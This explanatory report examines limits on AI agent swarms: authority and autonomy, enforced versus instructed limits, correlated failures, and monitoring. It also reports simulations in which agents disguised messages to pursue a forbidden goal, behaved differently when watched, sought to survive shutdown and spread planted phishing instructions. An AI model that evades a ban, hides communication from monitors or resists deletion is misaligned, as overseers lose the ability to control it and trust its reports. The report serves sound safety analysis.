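# Bounded autonomy for AI agent swarms: the case for caution and the conditions for wider freedom

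## What agent swarms are and how their freedom can be limited

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a company's own software. For example, a system that opens a company's accounts, finds an unpaid bill, compares it with the order and drafts the payment is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains what the bill means is not. Companies can now run hundreds or thousands of agents at once in groups called swarms, and many researchers and developers hesitate to let swarms act in the world with few limits. How reasonable this hesitation is depends on which limits they mean, because a swarm's freedom has at least nine parts, and a company can grant some of them while withholding the rest.

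### From one agent to a swarm

An agent combines a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, applies standing instructions and runs its steps one after another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, describes those steps as a loop in which the model plans its next action, the harness carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan again. The paper calls a system an agent only if the system has this loop, because the loop allows a change of course when a first attempt fails. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly with its Five Eyes partners, similarly distinguishes generative AI, which produces content for people to use, from agentic AI, which connects to other software and can act there without a person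 stepping in.

A company that wants two hundred agents needs to build only one, because the same design can run in many copies, each with its own context and behaving as a separate agent. Agents can also divide work among themselves. One agent, called the orchestrator, splits a task and hands the parts to other agents, called subagents. Commercial coding products already work this way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that some agents create their own subagents, while humans set the goals, constraints and permissions.

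The word "swarm" became common after July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026), defined it as a group of AIs that work together to accomplish a shared goal. This fits a planned team, such as an orchestrator with fifty subagents that search a large program for the same fault, but it leaves out groups that nobody planned. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding, but noted that agents working for different employees may still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. An agent that writes to a file can influence another that later reads it, even if neither sends a message. For questions of safety, then, a swarm is better defined as a large group of agents that work at the same time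 and can affect one another, whether or not anyone planned their cooperation.

The two kinds of group need limits in different places. A planned team has an owner and usually an orchestrator, so efforts to slow the team down can start there. Forty agents that belong to forty employees and happen to edit the same customer database share only that database, so a limit on the group has to be set there.

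### Authority and autonomy

People who talk about "giving agents more freedom" tend to conflate authority and autonomy. Authority is what an agent may and can do: its tools, its credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems), the data it can see and the systems it can reach. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person's approval. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use "agency" for something close to authority. In one of their examples, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has a great deal of autonomy and almost no agency. In another, an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has a great deal of agency but little autonomy.

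Commercial software has the same two controls. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, the sandbox setting determines what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask first. In one combination, Codex can only read files and never asks for approval. In the usual preset, it edits freely inside the project folder but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. A third combination, which OpenAI advises against, removes both the sandbox and the approval requests. Approval settings alone are therefore a poor guide to risk, because Codex never asks in either the first or the third combination but could do far more damage in the third.

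*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) divides authority into five levels. An agent at the lowest level only reasons over text that someone gives it. The next levels add safe local tools, then read access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft, and finally changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment. Two of the paper's example designs show that an agent can have a lot of autonomy with little authority, or the reverse. One agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal page without anyone's approval. Another updates official records, but only when a human operator triggers each step. Safin and Balta judge both workable even under strict compliance rules, and they reserve their doubts for systems that combine high authority with high autonomy. They argue from design and offer no measurements. They also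 point out, as people often miss, that approving an action does not make it easier to undo, so a payment is equally hard to recover whether or not a manager signed it.

### Nine dimensions

Authority and autonomy are still too coarse to describe a swarm's freedom, which has several dimensions. The most obvious is access to tools and credentials. In the cloud version of Codex, for example, passwords and keys are available while the software prepares the workspace but are removed before the agent starts. Another is network access, which can range from no connection to a list of named sites to the whole internet. Running time and computing budget limit how long a mistake can continue.

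The number of agents and the right to start more matter only for groups. Where agents can start others, Reid and colleagues hold that a new agent should generally get no more than a subset of its parent's permissions. Communication settings control which agents may write to which others and what form their messages take. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot sends a travel request to a booking agent in plain prose and leaves out the departure city. The booking agent guesses the city and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with a field for the departure city would have prevented this by showing that the field was blank. Lasting memory, meaning notes that an agent keeps after a task or shares with others, can preserve errors as well as useful lessons. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists memory and learned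 skills among the things that can make an agent different from the one its owner approved.

The last limits on the list concern spending, irreversible actions and human approval. Software practitioners interviewed or surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether the software allowed an action, but also whether they could undo it and work out afterwards what had happened. Approval can be required for only some actions. In the scientific computing system described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), agents read logs and edit a user's project files without asking, but need approval before they submit a computing job. OpenAI also lets a second agent review Codex's requests in place of the user. Its *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

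IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists three factors in its 2026 framework for agentic AI: the scope of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and the agent's level of autonomy. That is a fair short list for one agent, but in a swarm, freedom in one dimension can also weaken the limits on another. A cap of one hour and ten dollars per agent means little if each agent can start five more with their own caps, so the cap has to apply to the whole group. Letting an agent change its own settings is worse, because it could loosen all its other limits. *PegasusAI Studio* requires approval for any write outside the project folders for this reason, and OpenAI keeps Codex's own folder in a project read-only even where the agent may edit the files around it.

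### Bounded autonomy, instructed limits and enforced limits

Bounded autonomy is independent action within limits on authority, time, number and communication that people set beforehand. In *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI describes using Codex this way. Low-risk everyday actions go ahead without interruption inside a bounded environment, and higher-risk ones stop for review. Alglave (2026) defines bounded systems more strictly in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*. They may plan, delegate and act, but their tools, the data they can see and their stop conditions stay fixed, and no agent gains permissions through a handover from another. She contrasts them with adaptive systems, in which an agent may take on new tools or become an orchestrator as long as it follows written rules. Even bounded autonomy seems to her hard to achieve at present, because language models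 can disregard their instructions.

It therefore matters whether a limit is instructed or enforced. An instructed limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "do not contact suppliers". Outside software applies an enforced limit whatever the agent decides; for example, the agent may have no email account. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules. Written instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows. A rule can deny an action, require a person's approval or allow it, and the program checks denials first, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad ban. Lecturers at UT Austin teach students to look for boundaries that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

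Software that enforces limits can only block what it recognises. Anthropic warns that a rule which matches the text of a command does not catch every form in which the same program can run, and it recommends a sandbox where a restriction must hold. Some limits are also hard to write as software rules. It is easy to block payments above 5,000 euros that lack a signature, but harder to block payments that look odd, and an instruction may be the only way to express that second limit.

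An agent's technical permissions are also often wider than its scope, which consists of the task it was given and the systems it is authorized to use. If an agent can edit all supplier records but its task concerns only one supplier, it can alter the other records without breaking any enforced limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems treat what an agent is permitted to do separately from what it was asked to do. The older rule of least privilege narrows the gap by giving an agent only the permissions its task needs.

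### A scale for one agent

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, which was later followed by the related levels of driving automation. For agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are one scale among several, as the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows. The Feng scale measures autonomy by the role that remains for the user and treats that role as the developer's choice, so a very capable model can work under close direction and a weak one can run alone on a simple job.

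Their running example is a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. At the first level the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report on request. At the second level the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, they divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any moment. At the third level the user is a consultant, who can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but the agent leads and the user may have no means to take over the work. At the fourth level the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs a password, meets an obstacle it cannot get past or needs a signature for a consequential step. At the fifth level the user is an observer, who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

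The scale works well for one person and one agent, but it leaves out a lot about a group, including whether a human is involved. The level of each agent also doesn't determine the level of the whole system. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so an orchestrator is the user of its subagents. A subagent can therefore be at the lowest level, with an operator directing its every move, in a system that no human is watching.

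The levels also don't account for the number of agents. If two hundred agents at the fourth level each needed a signature every half hour, one approver would face four hundred requests an hour, or one every nine seconds, yet each agent would still be labelled "approver". Feng and colleagues already worry that someone supervising a single agent may approve requests without looking.

The scale also doesn't cover messages between agents, shared memory or the right to start more agents. The paper discusses groups only briefly. It suggests that a team of only first-level agents would wait for orders, and that a team of only fifth-level agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer, debug or audit it. These remarks are untested and concern how to build a useful team. The paper also proposes certificates that would cap an agent's level for a given set of tools and a given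 environment. In a swarm, the other agents are part of the environment, so on a strict reading every new agent would put all the existing certificates in doubt.

### Two hundred invoice agents

A hypothetical manufacturer receives invoices from several thousand suppliers and runs 200 agents to process them. An orchestrator assigns each invoice to an agent, which compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record. The company could restrict the agents tightly or give them more freedom.

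| Dimension | Tightly bounded version | Free version |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and credentials | Read records; add to a list of proposed payments | Also change suppliers' bank details and release payments |
| Network reach | The accounting system only | The internet and company email |
| Time and computing budget | Ten minutes per invoice, with a daily cap for the group | No cap |
| Number of agents | 200 | Any agent may start more |
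| Communication | A fixed form to the orchestrator | Free messages to one another and to suppliers |
| Lasting memory | None after each invoice | Shared notes that every agent can edit |
| Spending | None | Payments from the company's account |
| Irreversible actions | None | Payments and sent emails |
| Human approval | A clerk releases every payment | None; staff can read the logs |

The two versions are one step apart on Feng and colleagues' scale, since one has an approver and the other has observers. Most of their differences are in the other eight rows. Even the tight version has a good deal of autonomy, because its agents read thousands of records a day without asking anyone.

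The tight version also requires that whoever proposes a payment does not release it, whereas in the free version one agent can change a supplier's bank details and then pay the new account. Accountants have long insisted on separating these duties. Reid and colleagues count the separation among the practices of human organisations that carry over to agents, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats it as a control that software can enforce by requiring independent approval.

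If a supplier uses its own agent to answer email from the manufacturer's agents, that agent becomes part of the system, but the manufacturer has no control over its instructions, memory or limits. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can easily mistake such a system for one it governs alone.

Many settings lie between the two columns. For instance, the company might let the agents pay invoices under 500 euros to suppliers whose bank details have not changed for a year, have the payment software enforce a daily limit on the whole group's total payments, and leave everything else to the clerk.

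## Theory: why many agents pose risks that one agent does not

Two hundred agents are riskier than one partly because they do two hundred times as much work. Volume is one of six reasons to expect trouble from groups, and each reason depends on an assumption that is true of some swarms but not others. A small calculation usually shows how much the risk depends on the assumption. The probabilities in these calculations are illustrative, except where a named source measured them.

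### Rare failures and shared failures

If an agent has a probability p of making a serious mistake in any one task, the chance of at least one such mistake over n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1%, that chance is 63% over 1,000 tasks and above 99.99% over 10,000. Reducing it to 1% over 1,000 tasks would require a failure rate of only about one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a tester would need roughly 300,000 trials without a failure.

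The formula assumes that tasks fail independently and equally often. It also applies to one agent that works through a thousand tasks in a row, so the risk comes from the volume of work and not from having a group of agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue for the Cooperative AI Foundation, leaves out such risks for that reason. But a swarm gets through the same tasks sooner, which leaves less time to catch mistakes. An agent that takes ten minutes per task needs about a week of continuous work to finish a thousand, and its owner may notice the first mistake and stop it. Two hundred agents finish a thousand tasks in fifty minutes. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. One bad edit in a thousand does little harm if someone can undo it, but a single bad payment may be serious.

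Copies of the same model don't fail independently, however. Suppose each agent still fails on one task in a thousand, but a tenth of those failures strike every copy at once, for example because all of them misread a new invoice format. If 200 agents failed independently, the chance that all of them fail on their current task would be 0.001^200, which is effectively zero. With the shared failures, it is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. At six tasks an hour and eight hours a day, each agent finishes 10,000 tasks in about ten months, so their owner should expect the whole group to fail roughly once a year.

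The average number of failures is the same whether agents fail independently or together. But when failures are correlated, some happen two hundred at a time, and a company that can correct a few wrong invoices a day may have no way to correct two hundred before the payments go out. Correlation also lowers the chance of seeing any failure in a given period, because the failures are concentrated on fewer occasions. A swarm of near-identical copies can therefore have a better record than independence would predict until its first mass failure.

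A tenth is a guess, and the true share will vary between swarms. There is some evidence that shared errors are common even among different models. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance on tests with only a few wrong answers to choose from. Still, copies of one model with the same instructions presumably agree more often, and Reid and colleagues see no parallel to this in a workforce of independent thinkers.

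### The spread of errors and goals

Identical agents can fail together without any contact. Once agents exchange messages or share files, a mistake can also spread from one to another. Suppose an agent with a bad instruction passes it to k others, each of which accepts it with probability q and, if it does, passes it on in the same way. Each affected agent then affects kq others on average. The instruction dies out if kq is below 1 and can spread through the group if kq is above 1, the same threshold epidemiologists use for infections.

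If each agent writes to 20 others and q is 4%, then kq is 0.8, and the instruction reaches five agents on average, counting the first. Raising q by four percentage points, to 8%, raises kq to 1.6. The expected number of newly affected agents then grows at each step, from 1.6 to 2.6 to 4.1, and exceeds 100 at the tenth step if the swarm is large enough. About a third of such instructions still die out early by chance. The rest reach roughly 64% of a large swarm in which agents write to one another at random.

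This is the main theoretical argument for limits on communication. An owner who can't make the agents more sceptical can still cut the number of recipients. With q at 8%, going from 20 recipients to 12 brings kq down to 0.96, just below the threshold. Corrections also help, because an agent corrected after its third message won't send the other seventeen.

Several features of language models raise q. Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as legitimate. Developers also train models to be agreeable, and agreeable agents in a group move toward whatever their peers seem to believe, so q rises with every repetition.

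An average value of q can also hide an instruction that works on every agent. A measured rate of 4% could mean that each agent independently refuses 24 bad instructions out of 25. It could also mean that 24 of the 25 instructions fail on every copy and the last one works on all of them. For that last instruction, q is 100% and kq is 20. The average alone can't distinguish the two cases, and the second is a real possibility when the agents are copies of one model.

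A shared file has no fixed k, since any agent may open it. The AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, one of its agents invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and four agents then spent four days looking for the contents, although humans repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. Goals can spread the same way as this false belief, because agents can pass on a note containing a task as easily as one containing a fact.

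### Pooled discoveries and pooled permissions

Developers usually test agents one at a time, but a group can succeed at a task that each member would fail alone. Suppose a task requires five separate discoveries, and an agent has a 10% chance of making each of them during its run. An agent working alone makes all five once in 100,000 runs. If 100 agents work separately, the chance that any of them makes all five is about one in 1,000. If they share what they find, at least one of them almost certainly makes each discovery, and the group has all five more than 99.9% of the time. A developer who tested a single agent a thousand times would probably see no successes and would learn very little about what the group can do.

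People build swarms because a group of agents can do tasks that no single member can, whether the task is finding a fault in a large program or breaking into somebody else's computer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the harmless example of a financial report. One agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis and an orchestrator writes the report, which none of them could have produced alone. The paper suggests that general intelligence might first appear in this way, spread over a network, and that the sign to watch for is a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can. In a harmful case, CBS News reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the work.

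Pooling has demanding assumptions. Agents must recognise useful discoveries and pass them on intact, and they must not all have the same blind spots. If every copy would overlook the fifth discovery, running a thousand copies would not help. Similarity among agents therefore makes pooling less powerful, although it also makes mass failure more likely.

Agents can also combine their permissions. One agent might be able to read personnel files but have no email account, while another can send email but cannot open the files. Both may satisfy the rule of least privilege, yet together they can send a personnel file to an outsider. The agent without a permission asks the one that has it, and the second agent complies because it assumes the request is authorised, a pattern security engineers call a confused deputy. Limits on each agent do not prevent this, so the limit has to apply to what passes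 between them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose barriers between groups of agents with different functions. An agent that runs code, for example, would have to go through a monitored gateway to reach an agent that reads data.

Testing the whole group can reveal problems that single-agent tests miss, but it is much harder. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds in a closed environment, because failures of interaction take time to appear. Testers also have to repeat the runs, since the same starting point doesn't always lead to the same result. The number of possible interactions is also large, since two hundred agents form 19,900 pairs and even more groups of three.

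### More actions than people can review

Two hundred agents that each take 30 actions an hour produce 6,000 actions an hour. At 30 seconds per action, reviewing them all takes 50 hours of work, so a company would need 50 people reviewing at once without breaks, and few companies would run a swarm that way.

Organisations have always delegated work that managers can't check in full. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) argues that delegating to agents is different because meetings, sign-offs and audits developed around the pace of human work, and agents produce more than these can handle. People also tend to say when they are unsure, and their colleagues learn to read the signs. An AI model writes in much the same confident tone whether or not it has good grounds, so a reviewer can't use tone to decide which actions to check more closely.

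Even fifty reviewers might not be enough. If one action in a thousand is bad, a reviewer who reads 120 actions an hour meets a bad one about every eight hours, after approving about a thousand good ones. People are poor at this kind of work. The likely effects that Reid and colleagues list include excessive trust in automated output, approval by reflex and the gradual loss of the skills needed to judge the work.

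Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, concludes that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and that large swarms should be illegal. He offers no data for the number, but it is plausible. A reviewer who can check 120 actions an hour could cover four agents that each take 30 actions an hour, or 120 agents that each take one. A cap on agents therefore gives only rough control over what matters, the number of actions that need human judgement.

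Most practical proposals therefore have people review only some actions. If software clears routine, reversible actions and sends one in fifty to a person, a single reviewer can handle the swarm. Safety then depends on how accurately the software sorts actions. In a swarm that takes six bad actions an hour, software that recognises 90% of them lets about five through in an eight-hour day. That may be acceptable if all five can be undone. Sorting actions one at a time also misses harm that comes from a combination of actions, as with the personnel file, where opening the file and sending an email are both routine.

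### When restraint costs money

These problems all arise even when one company owns all the agents. When agents have different owners, competition adds another. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hypothetical fleet of a hundred fishing boats that receives a radio warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, some out of conscience and some for fear of a fine, while the other ten carry on and bring home a catch. Fewer boats may turn back next time. An agent that heeds a warning or stops to check a doubtful instruction is at the same disadvantage as the ninety boats. According to the essay, it has even less protection than they do, because agents don't yet have the norms, reputations and laws that reward restraint among people.

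The essay defines unruly swarms as populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even when each agent is individually aligned (made to act in accordance with human values). It gives two reasons to expect such swarms: aligned agents do not necessarily form an aligned collective, and no shared environment will contain only aligned agents.

Competition can make careless agents more common even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose 10% of agents ignore warnings, they earn 20% more per round than the careful ones, and customers shift their business in proportion to results. The ratio of careless to careful agents starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, so careless agents make up half the market after about twelve rounds. A fine can reverse the trend, but if inspectors catch only one violation in twenty, the fine has to exceed twenty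 times the extra profit from a violation.

This whole argument depends on the assumption that careless agents earn more than careful ones, which is built into the fishing thought experiment. Careful agents could earn more if customers could recognise them and were willing to pay extra. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty. Safety checks use computing time and slow an agent down, so where buyers can't see the benefit, the less careful agent wins on price. They propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but concede that it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

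The assumption does not hold by default inside a single company, because the company decides what to reward. But the company can easily recreate the problem. For example, an orchestrator that gives the next job to whichever subagent finished the last one fastest will favour subagents that skip checks.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The fishing boats have different goals, whereas two hundred copies that misread an invoice share one. Hammond and colleagues identify three kinds of failure, based on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

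Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were already old, but a stronger model would not help two drivers who follow opposite rules and have no time to talk.

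Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user cancel all but one later. This helps the individual user, but if everybody does it, nobody can find a table.

Agents collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete. After German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, investigators found that adoption had raised margins by 28% in local markets with two sellers. These programs were simpler than today's agents. Their developers need not have intended collusion, because a program can learn that colluding is profitable.

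Miscoordination, conflict and collusion need different remedies. Better models should reduce miscoordination, as Hammond and colleagues expect, but may make conflict and collusion worse, since more capable agents are better at pursuing their owners' interests and at cooperating unnoticed. Aligning agents with their owners does not remove conflict either, because the agents inherit their owners' disputes. Collusion is a particular problem for safety work, which often uses one model to check another and relies on the two not colluding.

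The catalogue also lists seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. Reid and colleagues instead base their framework on who can do something about a failure. They define a risk factor as a condition of the deployment, such as free-text messages between agents, that makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure. Prevention controls act before the failure, and recovery controls limit the damage afterwards. Regular tests show whether both kinds work, and the controls and tests all require basics such as logs and an identity for every agent. Reid and colleagues apply the framework to three settings: one organisation that governs every agent, several organisations that share a set of rules, and open environments such as the internet, where nobody is in charge. Each setting adds new risks to those of the one before, and a single company can apply fewer of the controls.

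| Source of risk | Factor in Hammond and colleagues | Factor in Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | Outside their scope | Background reliability of single agents |
| Shared failures | Network effects | Agents built on the same model |
| Spread of errors and goals | Network effects | Free-text messages; conformity |
| Pooled discoveries and permissions | Emergent agency | Delegation between agents; emergent behaviour |
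| Too many actions to review | No separate factor | Agents faster than human review |
| Competition | Selection pressures | Adaptation pressures, once several organisations take part |

Hammond and colleagues' other four factors are unequal information, feedback loops among agents that keep adapting to one another, the difficulty of making credible promises, and new openings for attackers. Reid and colleagues' framework is more useful for a company deciding how much freedom to give its own swarm. Five of the framework's six risks arise even when one company governs everything, and that company can then act on all five. For example, it can replace free-text messages with forms or run its agents on different models without asking anyone, but it can't make such changes to a supplier's agent.

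### When a group is safer than one agent

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, which they say include greater robustness and new ways to make single agents safe. Their catalogue of risks therefore can't establish whether a group is more dangerous than a single agent on balance, and there are credible theoretical arguments that it is not.

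In the simplest case, agents can check one another. Adding agents increases risk when any one of them can cause harm by itself, but reduces it when an action needs every agent's approval, because a mistake then requires all of them to fail together. If each agent fails one time in a thousand and the failures are independent, requiring two approvals reduces the chance of a bad action to one in a million.

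Extra checkers help much less when some errors are invisible to all of them. Suppose a worker errs once in 1,000 tasks and a checker misses one error in ten. One checker reduces undetected errors to one in 10,000 tasks, and three independent checkers reduce them to one in a million. Now suppose the checkers share a model or rely on the same document, so that 5% of errors are invisible to all of them, while each still misses one error in ten overall. Three checkers then let through about one error in 20,000 tasks, which is only half as many as one checker lets through. For three checkers to let through at most twice as many errors as independent ones would, no more than about one error in 1,000 could be invisible to all of them.

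That is a strict requirement, and current models probably don't meet it. The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found is a bad sign, although it can't be used directly in this calculation because it measures agreement on wrong answers, not missed errors. Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Barrak of a chain in which one agent planned, another executed and a third criticised. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier agents' errors.

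Using different models helps, but using independent sources of information seems to matter at least as much. The AI Village agents came from several companies and still believed in the contact list, because they were all looking at the same file. A checker that reads only the worker's summary will tend to repeat the worker's mistake, whatever model it runs on, so it needs to read the original invoice. It should also give its verdict before seeing the other checkers' verdicts, which Reid and colleagues recommend as a defence against conformity. The most independent check may be a source other than a model, such as a bank's own record of a supplier's account number, because it is not prone to the same errors as a language model.

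Tomašev and colleagues go further, arguing that a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single general intelligence. They reason that people would have to understand and align a thought process they can't see in one very powerful system, whereas much of what matters among many narrower agents happens in messages and transactions, which people can log, slow down, tax or forbid. Humans govern markets in roughly this way, without knowing what each trader is thinking.

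The proposal sets many conditions. The agents work in a market closed off from the open internet and from real financial systems, and everything that enters or leaves passes through a controlled channel. Each agent has an identity that can be traced to a legal owner. An agent may have to deposit a bond before it takes on a risky job, and automatic brakes slow or stop the market if, for example, the number of messages or new agents suddenly jumps. These rules address several of the dangers above quite directly. The brakes reduce kq, for instance, and the risk of losing a bond makes carelessness less profitable.

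The paper acknowledges that an enclosed market is useful only if it affects the world outside, and that every channel through which it does so is also a route for harm. It argues for four layers of defence (the market rules, the safety of each agent, monitoring and regulation) and expects them to be strong enough together if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If four layers each stopped 90% of failures independently, only one failure in 10,000 would get through. But the paper doesn't show that the layers would be independent, and the same language models might well be used in several of them.

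The third difficulty is that people can govern messages only if they can read them. Hammond and colleagues list steganography, or hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, as one way agents could collude. Reid and colleagues add that monitoring can push agents to hide messages this way when it conflicts with their objectives.

The case for governability is therefore strongest when each agent is narrow, with few tools and little authority, and when agents can affect one another only through a channel that somebody controls and can understand. Two hundred copies of one general-purpose coding agent that exchange free text and edit a common folder don't meet these conditions. Each copy has the broad abilities that make a single powerful system hard to oversee, and all the copies share the same blind spots.

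## Experiments: how groups of agents behave in test environments

Tomašev and colleagues propose governing a swarm through its messages, which works only if people can understand what the agents write. In September 2026 Emergence AI, a New York start-up, published simulations in which its researchers often could not understand the agents' messages. The company also reported that some agents had jointly pursued a forbidden goal, and journalists took this as proof that agents collude against safety limits. The results of an earlier run, published in May with much fuller data, were more mixed. One group of agents committed no violence, theft or arson in 15 days, and in the other groups nearly every attempt at bribery or vote-buying failed.

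### Eight simulated towns

According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, Emergence AI ran eight copies of a virtual town for 16 days, with ten agents in each. Seven towns used a single model each: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth used a mix of models. All the towns had the same rules, so that differences between the single-model towns would reflect the models. Agents had lasting memory and more than 120 tools, including web browsing and running code. Each agent had a name, a personality, a role such as conflict mediator and a life goal, according to the Bulgarian report *Нова притеснителна симулация*. The Grok town ended on the fourth day, when its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of the energy they needed to stay alive.

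Within days, the agents were shortening phrases and giving ordinary words new meanings, though nobody had told them to invent a language. The share of messages that the researchers could not understand rose to almost 55% in the Gemini town, about 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. It reached about 20% in the DeepSeek town and mostly stayed below 5% with Qwen and Mistral. The GPT agents dropped grammar and compressed their messages, while the Gemini agents became wordier and filled theirs with jargon.

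A message can be unreadable without being harmful. The researchers worked out some of the new terms, and several had legitimate uses. In the mixed town, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check to settle a dispute. Claude agents wrote "name-first" 1,065 times to mean taking responsibility for a claim by signing it. Mistral's agents repeated "ledger remembers who", a warning that no action goes unpunished, almost 5,000 times, and their town was still among the easiest to follow. Any team that works together for two weeks develops some shorthand, and a human monitor could learn these terms from a glossary. But the researchers could not interpret other phrases, such as "mouthless action-change". Even if the agents have nothing to hide, a monitor who can't understand half their messages can't tell which ones matter.

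Even if the agents had written in plain English, one person would have needed about 520 hours to read their 7.86 million words of conversation at 250 words a minute.

Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, sees clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent than expected. Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026) quotes him admitting that his team does not know exactly why the agents communicate this way. The change in language is weak evidence that they wanted to hide something. Exame recalls that negotiating chatbots at Facebook drifted into a compressed, repetitive English in 2017, and few people would think those programs were trying to be secretive.

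Nitta also argues that the most advanced models were the hardest to understand. He bases this on only seven models, one of which dropped out on the fourth day. The three that his team ranks highest (Claude, GPT and Gemini) are the three American models whose towns survived, so something in how American companies train their models could explain the pattern equally well.

The Claude town provides better evidence of evasion. Agents there worked out that the fastest way to grow their economy was to contact the outside world, which the researchers had explicitly forbidden. They kept trying to do so and disguised their messages about it. Nitta adds that they appeared to behave when they noticed someone watching. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, concludes from the simulations that agents can "easily" team up to get around safety restrictions. The Claude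 case does count as collusion, and nobody prompted the agents to defy the ban. But "easily" overstates the evidence, because La Nación describes this behaviour in only one of eight towns and reports no successful contact.

The most dramatic events followed shocks that the researchers introduced. In a phishing test described in 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, malicious instructions misled a group of ten agents, which leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in other agents. The simulated central bank ended up in flames. Theory predicts this kind of spread. But to tell whether the instruction could have kept spreading without the researchers' involvement, we would need to know how many agents were misled by the researchers' message and how many by a message from another agent.

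The researchers also planted a false claim that human lawmakers were about to close the agents' world. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents explored ways to survive deletion when they believed a shutdown might be coming. In another scenario, agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their own. The company stresses that such behaviour arose by itself through long interaction. That fairly describes the new vocabulary, but not the bank fire, which began with a planted message.

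Emergence AI has a commercial interest in these results because it builds agents, and software to coordinate them, for businesses. Nitta promotes what he calls a neuroformal approach, in which an agent must prove mathematically that an action is safe before the software carries it out. In *Emergence CEO Satya Nitta on making AI agents safe for enterprise use*, he tells Mishra that the company builds its own safeguards by pairing language models with such formal methods. The commercial interest doesn't make the observations false, but the experiment compared models, not safeguards, so it can't show that mathematical proofs would have prevented any of the trouble. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

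### One peaceful town and four troubled ones

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe the May run in enough detail for readers to check some of Emergence AI's claims. They also work for the company, but they published logs and prompts with their results. They ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days, using cheaper models than in September. Four towns had one model each, and the fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT agents.

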